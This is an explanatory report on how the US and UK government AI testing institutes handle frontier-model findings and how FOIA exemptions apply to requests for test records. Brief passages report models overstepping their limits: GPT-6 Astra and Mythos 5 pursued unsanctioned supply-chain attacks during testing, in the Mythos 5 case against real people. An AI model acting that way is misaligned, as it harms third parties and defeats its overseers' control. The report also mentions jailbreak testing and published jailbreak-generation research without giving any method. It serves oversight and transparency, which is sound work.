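# Legislative oversight and statutory publication duties for government AI testing findings

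## What the two institutes test and what records they hold

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom are government bodies that test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems released or nearing release. They test, for instance, whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a chemical weapon, and how easily a user can get around the safeguards meant to prevent this. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies provide their models voluntarily. The institutes report their findings to the developer and to other officials. Some findings become public, but many do not, and no statute in either country specifies which should.

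### Two offices without a statute

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the US Department of Commerce. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. President Donald Trump rescinded that order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute continued and was renamed CAISI that June. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Its testing agreements and model evaluations so far carry the older name.

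The *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), a procurement notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes AISI as a directorate of the department. AISI has no separate legal existence, so a letter to AISI is a letter to DSIT. It has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

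No statute established AISI or CAISI, so ministers and cabinet secretaries can rename either body, give it new work or stop it publishing without a vote. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Bills before Congress would establish CAISI in statute, and the UK government has had plans for a statute of its own.

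CAISI also has a much smaller budget than AISI. ABC News put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer also counted a government technology loan, which raised CAISI's total for the year to about $15 million. By that count, AISI's budget was almost six times as large.

### How a voluntary test runs

The US institute tests models under agreements with their developers. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after their public release, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. On May 5, 2026 the institute, now called CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of American developers to five. It also said it had renegotiated the older partnerships to match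 the commerce secretary's directives. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Neither announcement covers who may publish the results. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, concluded in July 2026 that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency on testing. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the section on the three newer agreements from its website later in May, without explanation.

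AISI has similar arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Microsoft signed with both governments at once. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with CAISI on ways of provoking unexpected behavior in AI systems, and research with AISI on high-risk capabilities and how well safeguards contain them. Microsoft promised to share what it learns, but that promise does not require the institutes to release their findings.

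The developer then gives the testers far more access than a paying customer gets. Companies frequently supply CAISI with model versions whose safeguards they have weakened or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave UK AISI "non-public tooling and safeguard details", according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Material like this would help a competitor or an attacker, and the government has it on file once a company hands it over.

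DSIT's procurement notice covers testing in chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, persuasion and deception, autonomous systems and several other fields. CAISI tests for a shorter list of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Both institutes have described in detail a test called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 the institutes jointly ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 through the test ten times. It reached step 17 on average and finished once, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Other tests target safeguards. Testers act as hostile users and look for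 a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to help with something it should refuse.

CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations, but its agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give regular feedback through a group of national security experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. The two institutes have had an agreement since April 2024 to test models jointly and share research. So several agencies, possibly in both the US and the UK, may hold the same result, and someone seeking it may have more than one place to ask.

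After testing, the institutes give feedback to the developer, and quite often the public sees no further steps. In September 2025, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements as a result of work by CAISI and AISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for details. OpenAI's post credited the American testers with insights about two novel vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. The companies therefore chose what the public learned about their own flaws. Developers also choose what to disclose in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. By Transformer's reading, the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI.

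### What each institute has published about named American models

In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. Their practices have since diverged.

UK AISI still names models in its publications, even when a finding is unflattering to a leading American product. Its publications list includes 2026 entries on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and, on September 28, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during AISI's own testing. That disclosure was awkward for AISI too, because the agents in the incident had acted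 against real people and organizations.

CAISI's recent reports, by contrast, use American models as points of comparison. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, rates the Chinese company's model as similar to GPT-5.2 in overall capabilities and to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment reports that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average, but does not name those models.

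This is partly because the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI has still published some work since the reported instruction, including its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The NIST news page also carries newer guidance from the center, including a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what a person could already do, which is open for comment until February 2027. ABC News therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

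No evaluation is devoted to an American model. It is also not clear that June was the turning point, because the last joint report on an American model in AISI's list is the one on o1, from a year and a half earlier.

### The White House review

The United States has had a second channel for examining models before release since the summer of 2026. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Based on this process, the director of the NSA decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Within the same 60 days, the departments also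 had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

NIST has only a consulting role under the order, which does not name CAISI, although Reuters describes the center as playing a role in the resulting framework. The order rules out its use as authority for mandatory licensing. The White House was keen to keep expectations low, and posted on the day of signing that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

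The terms of access include "confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements". The government may share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for publishing them. The framework itself is not public either, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. A person looking for the government's view of an American model may have to seek two sets of records, one made under CAISI's agreements and one made under the order, and much of the second was probably classified from the start.

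### What "domestic" means in Britain

In the United States, a domestic frontier model is one from an American company. The term is harder to define for the UK, because AISI spends most of its effort on models from American firms. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American group, and it has agreements with both governments. If "domestic" meant "British-owned", it would cover almost none of the frontier models AISI tests. A sensible definition for the UK therefore includes models from the American companies with which AISI has agreements.

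When DSIT decides whether to release a finding about GPT-6 Astra, the finding concerns a foreign company's product. That company cooperated with the testing, and a foreign government may have helped. An American agency with a finding about Kimi K3 is also dealing with a foreign company's product, but it has no agreement with the developer to protect.

### May, must, and to whom

Arguments about disclosure get muddled when people run together whether an institute may publish, whether it must, and who gets to read the result.

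AISI may publish its findings and regularly does. CAISI may also publish, unless its superiors object. This power leaves the choice to each institute and its superiors, who can change their minds quickly, as the reported instruction of June 2026 illustrates. A developer who takes part voluntarily can also ask for confidentiality in return for access.

A publication duty is a legal rule that requires an institute to publish certain findings, even if the minister or the company doesn't want it to. Neither institute has such a duty. Freedom-of-information laws in both countries require agencies to release records only when someone requests them, and exemptions allow agencies to withhold some records.

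A committee of Congress or Parliament can receive a finding in confidence and read all of it without the public learning anything. That may be enough for someone who wants better-informed legislators, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy the model. When a bill requires an institute to "report" its findings, whether the public will see them depends partly on who the bill names as the recipient.

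### The example file

The routes to disclosure are easier to compare if each one has to deal with the same records. Suppose, then, that an institute tests a well-known company's new model before release and finds that users can bypass its safeguards. The case is invented. The resulting file holds five documents:

- (a) the testing agreement between the institute and the developer;
- (b) technical details that the developer supplied, such as how its safeguards work and what tools it uses to monitor them;
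- (c) the institute's own scores and its conclusion that the safeguards fail;
- (d) the working method of the bypass, in enough detail for a reader to repeat it;
- (e) an internal memo that advises officials on what to do about it.

Document (c) is the finding in the strict sense, meaning what the institute itself measured or concluded rather than what the company told it. Most people who want disclosure want this document. Document (d) has the best case for secrecy, at least until the developer has fixed the flaw, because publishing it would show everyone how to use the bypass. Whether to disclose the others is arguable. The agreement might reveal that the institute promised silence, the technical details belong to the company, and the memo would show whether officials took the problem seriously.

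The file is plausible. In December 2025 UK AISI announced that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. That is roughly a one-sentence summary of document (c), though UK AISI did not indicate which company's model had which flaw.

Real files will be messier than this one, because scores and attack transcripts can share a page and a conclusion may make little sense without some of the developer's details. The boundary of (d) isn't fixed either. In February 2026, AISI itself published a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

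## How to request US testing records under the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, citizen or not, ask a US federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency must release what it finds unless one of nine exemptions applies, and a requester who disagrees can sue. CAISI is part of NIST, so a request for the example file goes to NIST's FOIA officer.

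NIST could probably withhold the developer's technical details (b) and much of the internal memo (e). Document (c), which contains the institute's scores and its conclusion that the safeguards fail, is harder to withhold. The outcome depends mostly on whether that information counts as "obtained from a person" under Exemption 4, and on the legal form of the testing agreement, which NIST has not published.

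### Describing the record

FOIA covers only records that already exist, so NIST doesn't have to answer questions, write a summary or run a new test. The requester has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them, and asking for "everything about GPT-6 Astra" is likely to lead to a dispute. In March 2026 a federal judge in Washington found part of a request to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) too vague because it sought any material that "mentions" the tax authorities of five countries, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a running digest of rulings. Five days later another judge in the same court accepted a request for records sufficient to show particular facts about an immigration program.

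A request for the example file should name the model, the developer and a range of dates. It should ask for the final evaluation report, the scores, and any version of either that CAISI sent to the developer. The versions sent to the developer matter under Exemption 5. The request should also give all three of the center's names, because a search for "CAISI" may miss a record from 2024.

The testing agreement (a) is worth requesting separately. It is probably short, so NIST can process it faster than technical reports, and its terms would resolve legal questions that determine how NIST handles the other requested records.

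### Deadlines and expedited processing

Agencies have 20 business days to respond to a request, as Walker (2026), the acting chief privacy officer of the IRS, reminded staff in *Obligations under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. An agency can take ten more in unusual circumstances, such as when it must consult another agency. By the deadline, it must decide what it will release and what it will withhold, but it can send the documents later.

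Agencies routinely miss these deadlines. The public filed a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, a million more than a decade earlier, and the backlog reached an all-time high, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. A simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. Courts sometimes give agencies extra time. In October 2026, a judge renewed a pause in a case against the Food and Drug Administration for another six months, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

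A requester can ask the agency to process a request ahead of others. The statute provides for this expedited processing when there is a "compelling need", which means either that delay could threaten someone's life or safety, or that a person whose main work is informing the public urgently needs to report on government activity. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite. A company curious about a competitor could not make a decent case, but a journalist could make one for the example file if the model were about to go on sale with safeguards that the government knew to be broken.

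Expedited processing is worth requesting at the start. In April 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight asked a court to order the release of Justice Department training documents before a former attorney general testified to Congress. According to FOIA Advisor, the judge agreed that the documents would be highly relevant to the testimony but refused because the group had not shown that it was entitled to expedited processing.

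### The developer's right to object

If NIST thinks it may have to release a company's confidential information, it must first notify the company in writing, under the Commerce Department regulation *Confidential commercial information* (in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations). The company then has seven working days to object, or ten if it asks for an extension. It must identify the passages it wants withheld and explain why each qualifies. If it misses the deadline, the department assumes it has no objection.

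NIST weighs the objection but doesn't have to accept it. If it decides to release the material anyway, it must tell the developer why and then wait another seven to ten working days. This gives the developer time to file what lawyers call a "reverse FOIA" suit. The Supreme Court allowed such suits in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), where a carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing its employment records. NIST must tell the requester about the notice and any lawsuit.

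The regulation in effect lets a company mark "portions of its submissions" as confidential when it submits them. Most developers presumably mark everything in document (b). They can't mark document (c) this way because they didn't submit it. NIST may still choose to consult them, and probably would, given how much CAISI depends on their goodwill.

### Appeal, lawsuit and burden of proof

A requester who gets a refusal has at least 90 days to appeal within the Commerce Department, which then has 20 working days to decide. An appeal is free and requires only a letter. The requester must appeal before suing, unless the agency has missed its deadline. Suing too early doesn't always end the case. In an October 2026 case, the advocacy group Public Citizen had sued the Justice Department prematurely, and the judge let it supplement its complaint but did not give it the early ruling it wanted.

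In court, the agency has to prove that an exemption applies. The judge decides the question without deferring to the agency and may read the documents in private, as the 1993 ruling in *Church of Scientology of Texas v. Internal Revenue Service* sets out. Agencies usually submit a sworn statement from an official and a list, known as a Vaughn index, that gives the reason for each deletion.

Two other rules limit what an agency can withhold. It must release any "reasonably segregable portion" of a record, which means blacking out the exempt parts and releasing the rest. Since 2016, it can withhold most exempt documents only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

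Judges enforce the requirement that agencies justify withholding records. In one of the March 2026 rulings that FOIA Advisor collected, the IRS failed to do so partly because it hadn't addressed whether release would cause foreseeable harm or whether parts of the records could be released separately. In another, the National Cancer Institute claimed that a medical journal's correspondence was confidential, but its witness could not explain how they knew what the journal kept private. The judge gave the agency a second chance to supply evidence. Judges often do this, and it adds months each time.

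A lawsuit can also speed up an agency that has been ignoring a request. The Interior Department produced nothing on nine requests from one plaintiff until he sued. It then suddenly sped up, and a judge ordered it to pay his legal fees. But another requester, who had waited two years for the Bureau of Land Management, got no fees because the judge attributed the eventual release to slow processing rather than the lawsuit. Anyone without a lawyer willing to work for free therefore risks having to pay their own legal fees, even if the agency releases the records.

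### Exemption 1: classified records

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified in the interest of national security. CAISI can test in classified settings, and a document that shows how to get a model to help with a chemical weapon is an obvious candidate for classification. However, President Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classification limits what NIST can withhold this way. Officials may not classify information to avoid embarrassment. They may classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official taking part.

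Courts still give agencies a lot of room on Exemption 1 claims. In April 2026, the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, won a case over its proposals to put foreign companies on an export blacklist. The department's first explanation did not settle the matter, so the judge asked for more. The judge accepted the exemption after the department described specific harms, such as revealing what intelligence agencies could collect.

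So the classification of document (c) matters more than its contents. An unclassified score is open to argument under the other exemptions. A properly classified one is almost certainly out of reach, and that probably goes for many results of the White House review. (The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for the framework behind that review.)

### Exemption 5: internal deliberation

Exemption 5 protects memos within or between agencies that a private party couldn't obtain in a lawsuit. Agencies most often use it to withhold advice that officials give before a decision, on the theory that officials will speak more frankly if nobody outside can read it. Document (e), the memo to officials, is a typical example. NIST would still have to explain what harm releasing it would cause, and the facts in the memo are usually not exempt unless they can't be separated from the advice. The memo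 would lose this protection if officials formally adopted it as their policy.

Document (c) fits badly because a measured failure rate is a fact and a final evaluation is the institute's finished work. NIST might argue that CAISI only advises others, so even its final report is one step in someone else's decision. That argument is stronger for a recommendation than for a table of results.

CAISI's practice of sharing findings with developers further weakens the case for withholding them under Exemption 5. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters between an agency and Native American tribes as internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. An AI company receiving a report on its own product is in a similar position. Requesters should therefore ask for the version sent to the developer. NIST may be able to call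 its working draft internal, but it would struggle to say the same of a report it had emailed to OpenAI.

### Whether a government score is "obtained from a person"

Companies rely on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information "obtained from a person" that is privileged or confidential.

Trade secrets are the narrower category. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) requires a direct link between the secret and the process of making a product. In 2001 the court ruled that information about airbags' features and performance was not a trade secret, because it described the end product and not how the manufacturer made it. By the same logic, the rate at which a model's safeguards fail is not a trade secret, though the design of the safeguards, in document (b), might well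 be.

Most disputes are about the other category, which covers information that is commercial or financial, comes from a person, and is privileged or confidential. Courts find nearly anything about a business "commercial". But in a 2023 case about the names of government contractors, the D.C. Circuit held that the information must be commercial in its own right, and that the commercial consequences of disclosure are not enough by themselves. A developer therefore can't win merely by showing that a bad score would drive away customers, though a judge could still decide that a security score for a commercial product is commercial by nature.

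Document (c) has its best chance of release under Exemption 4's requirement that the information come from a person. A "person" can be a company, a charity or a foreign government, but not a US federal agency, according to Department of Justice training slides. The department's Office of Information Policy therefore says in its *OIP Guidance* that Exemption 4 can't protect information an agency generates itself, even if it is extremely valuable and cost a great deal to produce. The guidance cites *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), which concerned a request for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy directives. In that case, the Supreme Court recognized a limited privilege for the government's own commercial information, but under Exemption 5 and with government contracting in mind.

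A company's confidential information, however, still counts as the company's when an agency copies it into a government document. In *Gulf & Western v. United States* (1979), the D.C. Circuit allowed the government to withhold a contractor's information even though it appeared in a government audit report. In *OSHA Data/CIC v. Department of Labor* (2000), another appeals court treated an injury rate calculated by the Labor Department as information from employers, because they had supplied the numbers.

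By contrast, in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1999), the health department's auditors had added their own analysis to what the hospital told them, and the court held that Exemption 4 did not cover that analysis. In 2012 a judge in a case about federal loan guarantees for nuclear reactors similarly reasoned that information still comes from the company if an agency repeats or slightly modifies it, but becomes the agency's own if the agency substantially reworks it.

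CAISI's score looks more like the hospital audit than the injury rate, because CAISI's testers choose or write the attacks, run them against the model and count the failures. The developer didn't give CAISI the score and may not have seen it until CAISI sent it.

The developer could reasonably reply that every line of the test transcript came from a model it lent to the government in confidence, perhaps with the safeguards weakened, so the score just describes the company's secret. This argument is too broad, because every audit describes the affairs of the company under audit. If that were enough, government analysis of a business would almost never count as the government's own. The argument works better for individual details. If the report explains how a particular safety filter operates, NIST can black out that explanation and still release the score.

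The line isn't always clear, though. The department's slides mention agency inspections as one way officials might end up summarizing a company's own information, so a judge would want to know how CAISI arrived at each figure. A foreign government also counts as a person, so in joint testing, a score that UK AISI produced and passed to CAISI would come from a person, even though an identical score from CAISI's staff would not. NIST could then argue that the UK AISI score was commercial and confidential.

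A score that CAISI's own staff produced probably falls outside Exemption 4. However, none of these cases involved an AI evaluation, and a developer with a new model to sell would have good reason to argue that the exemption applies.

### What "confidential" has meant since Argus Leader

For information that does come from the developer, the question is whether it is confidential. For decades, courts generally asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in from food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether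 the assurance is required.

This was a major win for companies, and document (b) would easily pass. Developers keep their monitoring tools secret, and the testing agreement very likely commits the government to do the same. The test makes less sense for document (c), since it's odd to ask whether OpenAI customarily keeps private a number that the government produced. Developers also publish some of their own safety results in system cards, and they can't claim secrecy for those results.

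The 2016 rule on foreseeable harm has brought part of the older test back. It didn't apply in *Argus Leader*, because the newspaper had filed its request in 2011. In March 2026, a judge applied both the rule and *Argus Leader* in a case brought by the *Washington Post*'s publisher, FOIA Advisor reported. The publisher had asked the federal road safety agency for crash data on cars with driver-assistance systems. The judge let the agency withhold Tesla's software version information and its written accounts of accidents. Tesla had explained how it kept them private, and the agency had routinely granted its requests for confidential treatment. But the agency lost on data from other manufacturers, because their requests for confidential treatment didn't prove that they kept the data secret. The judge found that the harm from disclosure was still in dispute for one kind of Tesla data, which covers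 the conditions in which the system is designed to operate.

Three points carry over to AI testing. A promise of secrecy from CAISI would help a developer's case but could not create an exemption on its own. Each company has to show how it treats its own information and can't rely on industry practice. It probably won't help a requester to argue that any user could discover the same weakness by chatting with the model. The *Post* made a similar argument, that Tesla drivers could see individual data points in their cars, and the judge held that this did not make the combined data public.

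### The Trade Secrets Act

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The D.C. Circuit has read the Act as covering at least everything that Exemption 4 covers. NIST therefore can't release document (b) unless a statute or valid regulation authorizes the release, even if it judges that the public would benefit.

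The Act also refers to information that officials learn through an agency's own examinations, which might seem to include CAISI's tests. This could make an official hesitant to publish a score on their own initiative, but it shouldn't stop them from answering a FOIA request. If no exemption applies, FOIA requires the release, which gives the official legal authority to disclose the record.

The foreseeable-harm rule does not apply to disclosures that the law prohibits, so agencies can try to avoid it by citing the Trade Secrets Act. They argue that releasing a record covered by Exemption 4 is a crime under that Act, so they do not need to prove harm. The judge in the Tesla case still considered whether disclosure would cause harm.

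### Exemption 3 and the five-year rule

Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold records that another statute requires it, or on certain conditions allows it, to keep secret. The foreseeable-harm rule doesn't apply to this exemption. The judge in the export blacklist case also took the view that agencies need not separate out the harmless parts of such records. The NSA's secrecy statute is especially broad and covers its activities in general, so a request to it for test results would almost certainly fail. One proposal in Congress would give CAISI its own withholding clause.

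For NIST records, the main statutory obstacle is 15 U.S.C. 3710a, which governs cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. Both can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but the laboratory can't pay the partner. The laboratory must not disclose confidential business information it obtains from its partner, a rule that adds little to Exemption 4. It may also keep the results of the joint research confidential for up to five years if they would have been confidential business information had the partner supplied them.

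This second rule removes the requester's best argument, which is that Exemption 4 doesn't cover a score produced by CAISI's own staff because the score doesn't come from a person. Under a CRADA, the score is treated as if it had come from the developer. If the developer had discovered the failing safeguards itself and kept quiet about them, that finding would probably be confidential business information, so NIST could withhold its own finding for five years. A result from December 2026 might stay secret until December 2031, when few people would still be using the model.

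NIST would have to choose to withhold results, since the statute uses the word "may" for them. Courts have had few chances to examine the rule. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists two cases, from 1996 and 2002, in which trial courts accepted the CRADA statute as a ground for withholding.

### Whether the testing agreements are CRADAs

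NIST has not made this public. It called the 2024 arrangements memoranda of understanding, and a NIST bulletin on the May 2026 deals refers only to "agreements" for evaluations and "targeted research".

NIST explicitly labels some of its agreements as CRADAs. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced one in March 2026 between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analyzing data without exposing it. NIST can also borrow a company's model without a CRADA. Its *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a standard contract for a program that tests chatbots from outside providers, rests on NIST's general powers over measurement and AI, not on the CRADA statute.

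This suggests that the testing agreements may not be CRADAs, but the evidence is weak. A memorandum could meet the statute's definition without using the name, and "targeted research" with a company sounds like the kind of work CRADAs are meant for. Developers may also have signed a separate CRADA by joining NIST's large consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. It was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026, when it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). According to NIST's notice inviting new members, they must sign a consortium CRADA. NIST might try to connect a test to that contract, although a private evaluation of one company's unreleased model would be an odd project for a consortium.

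Requesting document (a) is the quickest way to find out. Its opening paragraphs would probably cite the statute NIST relied on, and a later clause may promise confidentiality. The company can claim Exemption 4 for details such as security arrangements. It would have more trouble claiming the exemption for the whole agreement, since the government also negotiated and signed it.

### Secrecy for the bypass itself

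Document (d) has the strongest moral case for secrecy but not the strongest legal one. If government testers invented the jailbreak, it isn't information from a person. It also isn't advice, so Exemption 5 is a poor match. Agencies used to withhold security-sensitive material like this under Exemption 2, as the Navy did with maps of explosives stores, but the Supreme Court held in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) that the exemption covers only personnel matters.

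When NIST investigates a building collapse, Congress allows its director to withhold information whose release might endanger the public, and a court upheld this in 2011 in *Quick v. Department of Commerce*. No equivalent exception covers AI testing, but NIST could still withhold the method if it is classified, or under the five-year rule if the agreement is a CRADA. NIST could also black out whatever the method reveals about the developer's own defenses, which would often make the method unusable. A requester who only wants the finding can avoid these disputes by excluding the method from the request.

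### What earlier requests produced

The journalist Todd Feathers made one of the few public requests about the institute. In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (2024), he asked for the agendas and minutes of every consortium meeting, including those of its steering committee and working groups. NIST sent an interim response with documents attached, then another letter. MuckRock, the website that hosts the request, lists it as completed.

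In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, made a much broader request. It asked for all institute documents from January 2023 to the day of Trump's second inauguration that contained words such as "misinformation" or "harmful bias", including communications between staff and consortium members (ADF 2025). The group suspected that the government was pressing companies to censor their models. The letter's precise search terms and dates are useful, but such a broad request gives an agency a lot to read before it can release anything.

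Neither request sought an evaluation of a model, so neither forced NIST to take a position on scores. Minutes and emails raise easier questions.

The closest recent ruling on records about an AI system involves a different agency, the IRS. Tax Analysts, a nonprofit publisher, sued the IRS on May 8, 2025, for the "data cards" that describe the agency's AI models (PacerMonitor, 2025). The IRS argued that Exemption 7(E), which protects law-enforcement techniques, covered much of the information. On October 14, 2026, Judge Cooper granted the IRS's motion in part and denied it in part, according to the Department of Justice summary.

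The case is only a partial guide because the IRS enforces tax law and was describing its own tools, whereas CAISI enforces nothing and tests other people's products. NIST would therefore find Exemption 7(E) hard to use. The timing may be more instructive. The mixed ruling came 17 months after the complaint, and a developer can release several new models in that time.

### The exemptions applied to the example file

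The table assumes that CAISI's own staff ran the test and that NIST still holds all five documents.

| Document | NIST's best grounds for withholding | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Testing agreement | Exemption 4 for business details that the developer supplied | NIST should release most of it, with some passages blacked out |
| (b) Developer's technical details | Exemption 4, backed by the Trade Secrets Act; Exemption 3 as well if the agreement is a CRADA | NIST withholds nearly all of it |
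| (c) Scores and conclusion | Exemption 1 if classified; Exemption 3 for up to five years if the agreement is a CRADA; Exemption 4 only for details from the developer | If unclassified and not under a CRADA, the requester has the better argument, but may have to sue |
| (d) Method of the bypass | Exemption 1 if classified; Exemption 3 for up to five years if the agreement is a CRADA; Exemption 4 for what it reveals about the developer's defenses | NIST will resist and probably withhold the working details, though its grounds are weak if neither classification nor a CRADA applies |
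| (e) Internal memo | Exemption 5; Exemption 1 for any classified passages | NIST withholds the advice and should release facts that it can separate |

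## The lawsuit over the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models

In September 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies to obtain the framework behind the White House's review of unreleased AI models. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The suit seeks the review's rules and the participants' names. It doesn't seek test findings, so even a complete victory would not release anything like document (c) in the example file, which contains the institute's scores and conclusion. But the case shows which exemptions the government uses against requests about AI testing, and some of the government's arguments could apply to findings too.

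### What outsiders know about the framework

Officials had until the start of August to finish the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said that just because things were unclassified did not mean the White House was going to "broadcast them to everyone."

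The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed the framework at the White House. Most of what the public knows comes from people who heard about those talks. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither phrase had a clear definition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework.

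Developers submit a covered model when it is nearly finished. The model then sits in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees reportedly face limits on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model, so the results may be spread across agencies.

### From the requests to the lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It requested six categories of records. Three concerned the framework: its text, the companies involved or considered, and the legal authority for it. The other three covered the terms, companies and legal authority of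 GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July, through which the government and AI companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

The group also worried about how officials were already using their influence over AI releases. In June the export-control bureau had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 returned first, for an undisclosed set of "trusted partners", and the bureau lifted its controls on both models on June 30. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) called the result a secret "de facto regulatory regime", despite the label "voluntary".

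None of the agencies granted expedited processing. According to the group's lawyer in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the Treasury and the export-control bureau didn't acknowledge the requests. The science office refused to accept a request sent as an attachment, so she had to paste the text into an email, which restarted the office's response period. The Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) does show a backlog of 144 requests for the quarter ending in June, although only 13 new requests arrived that quarter.

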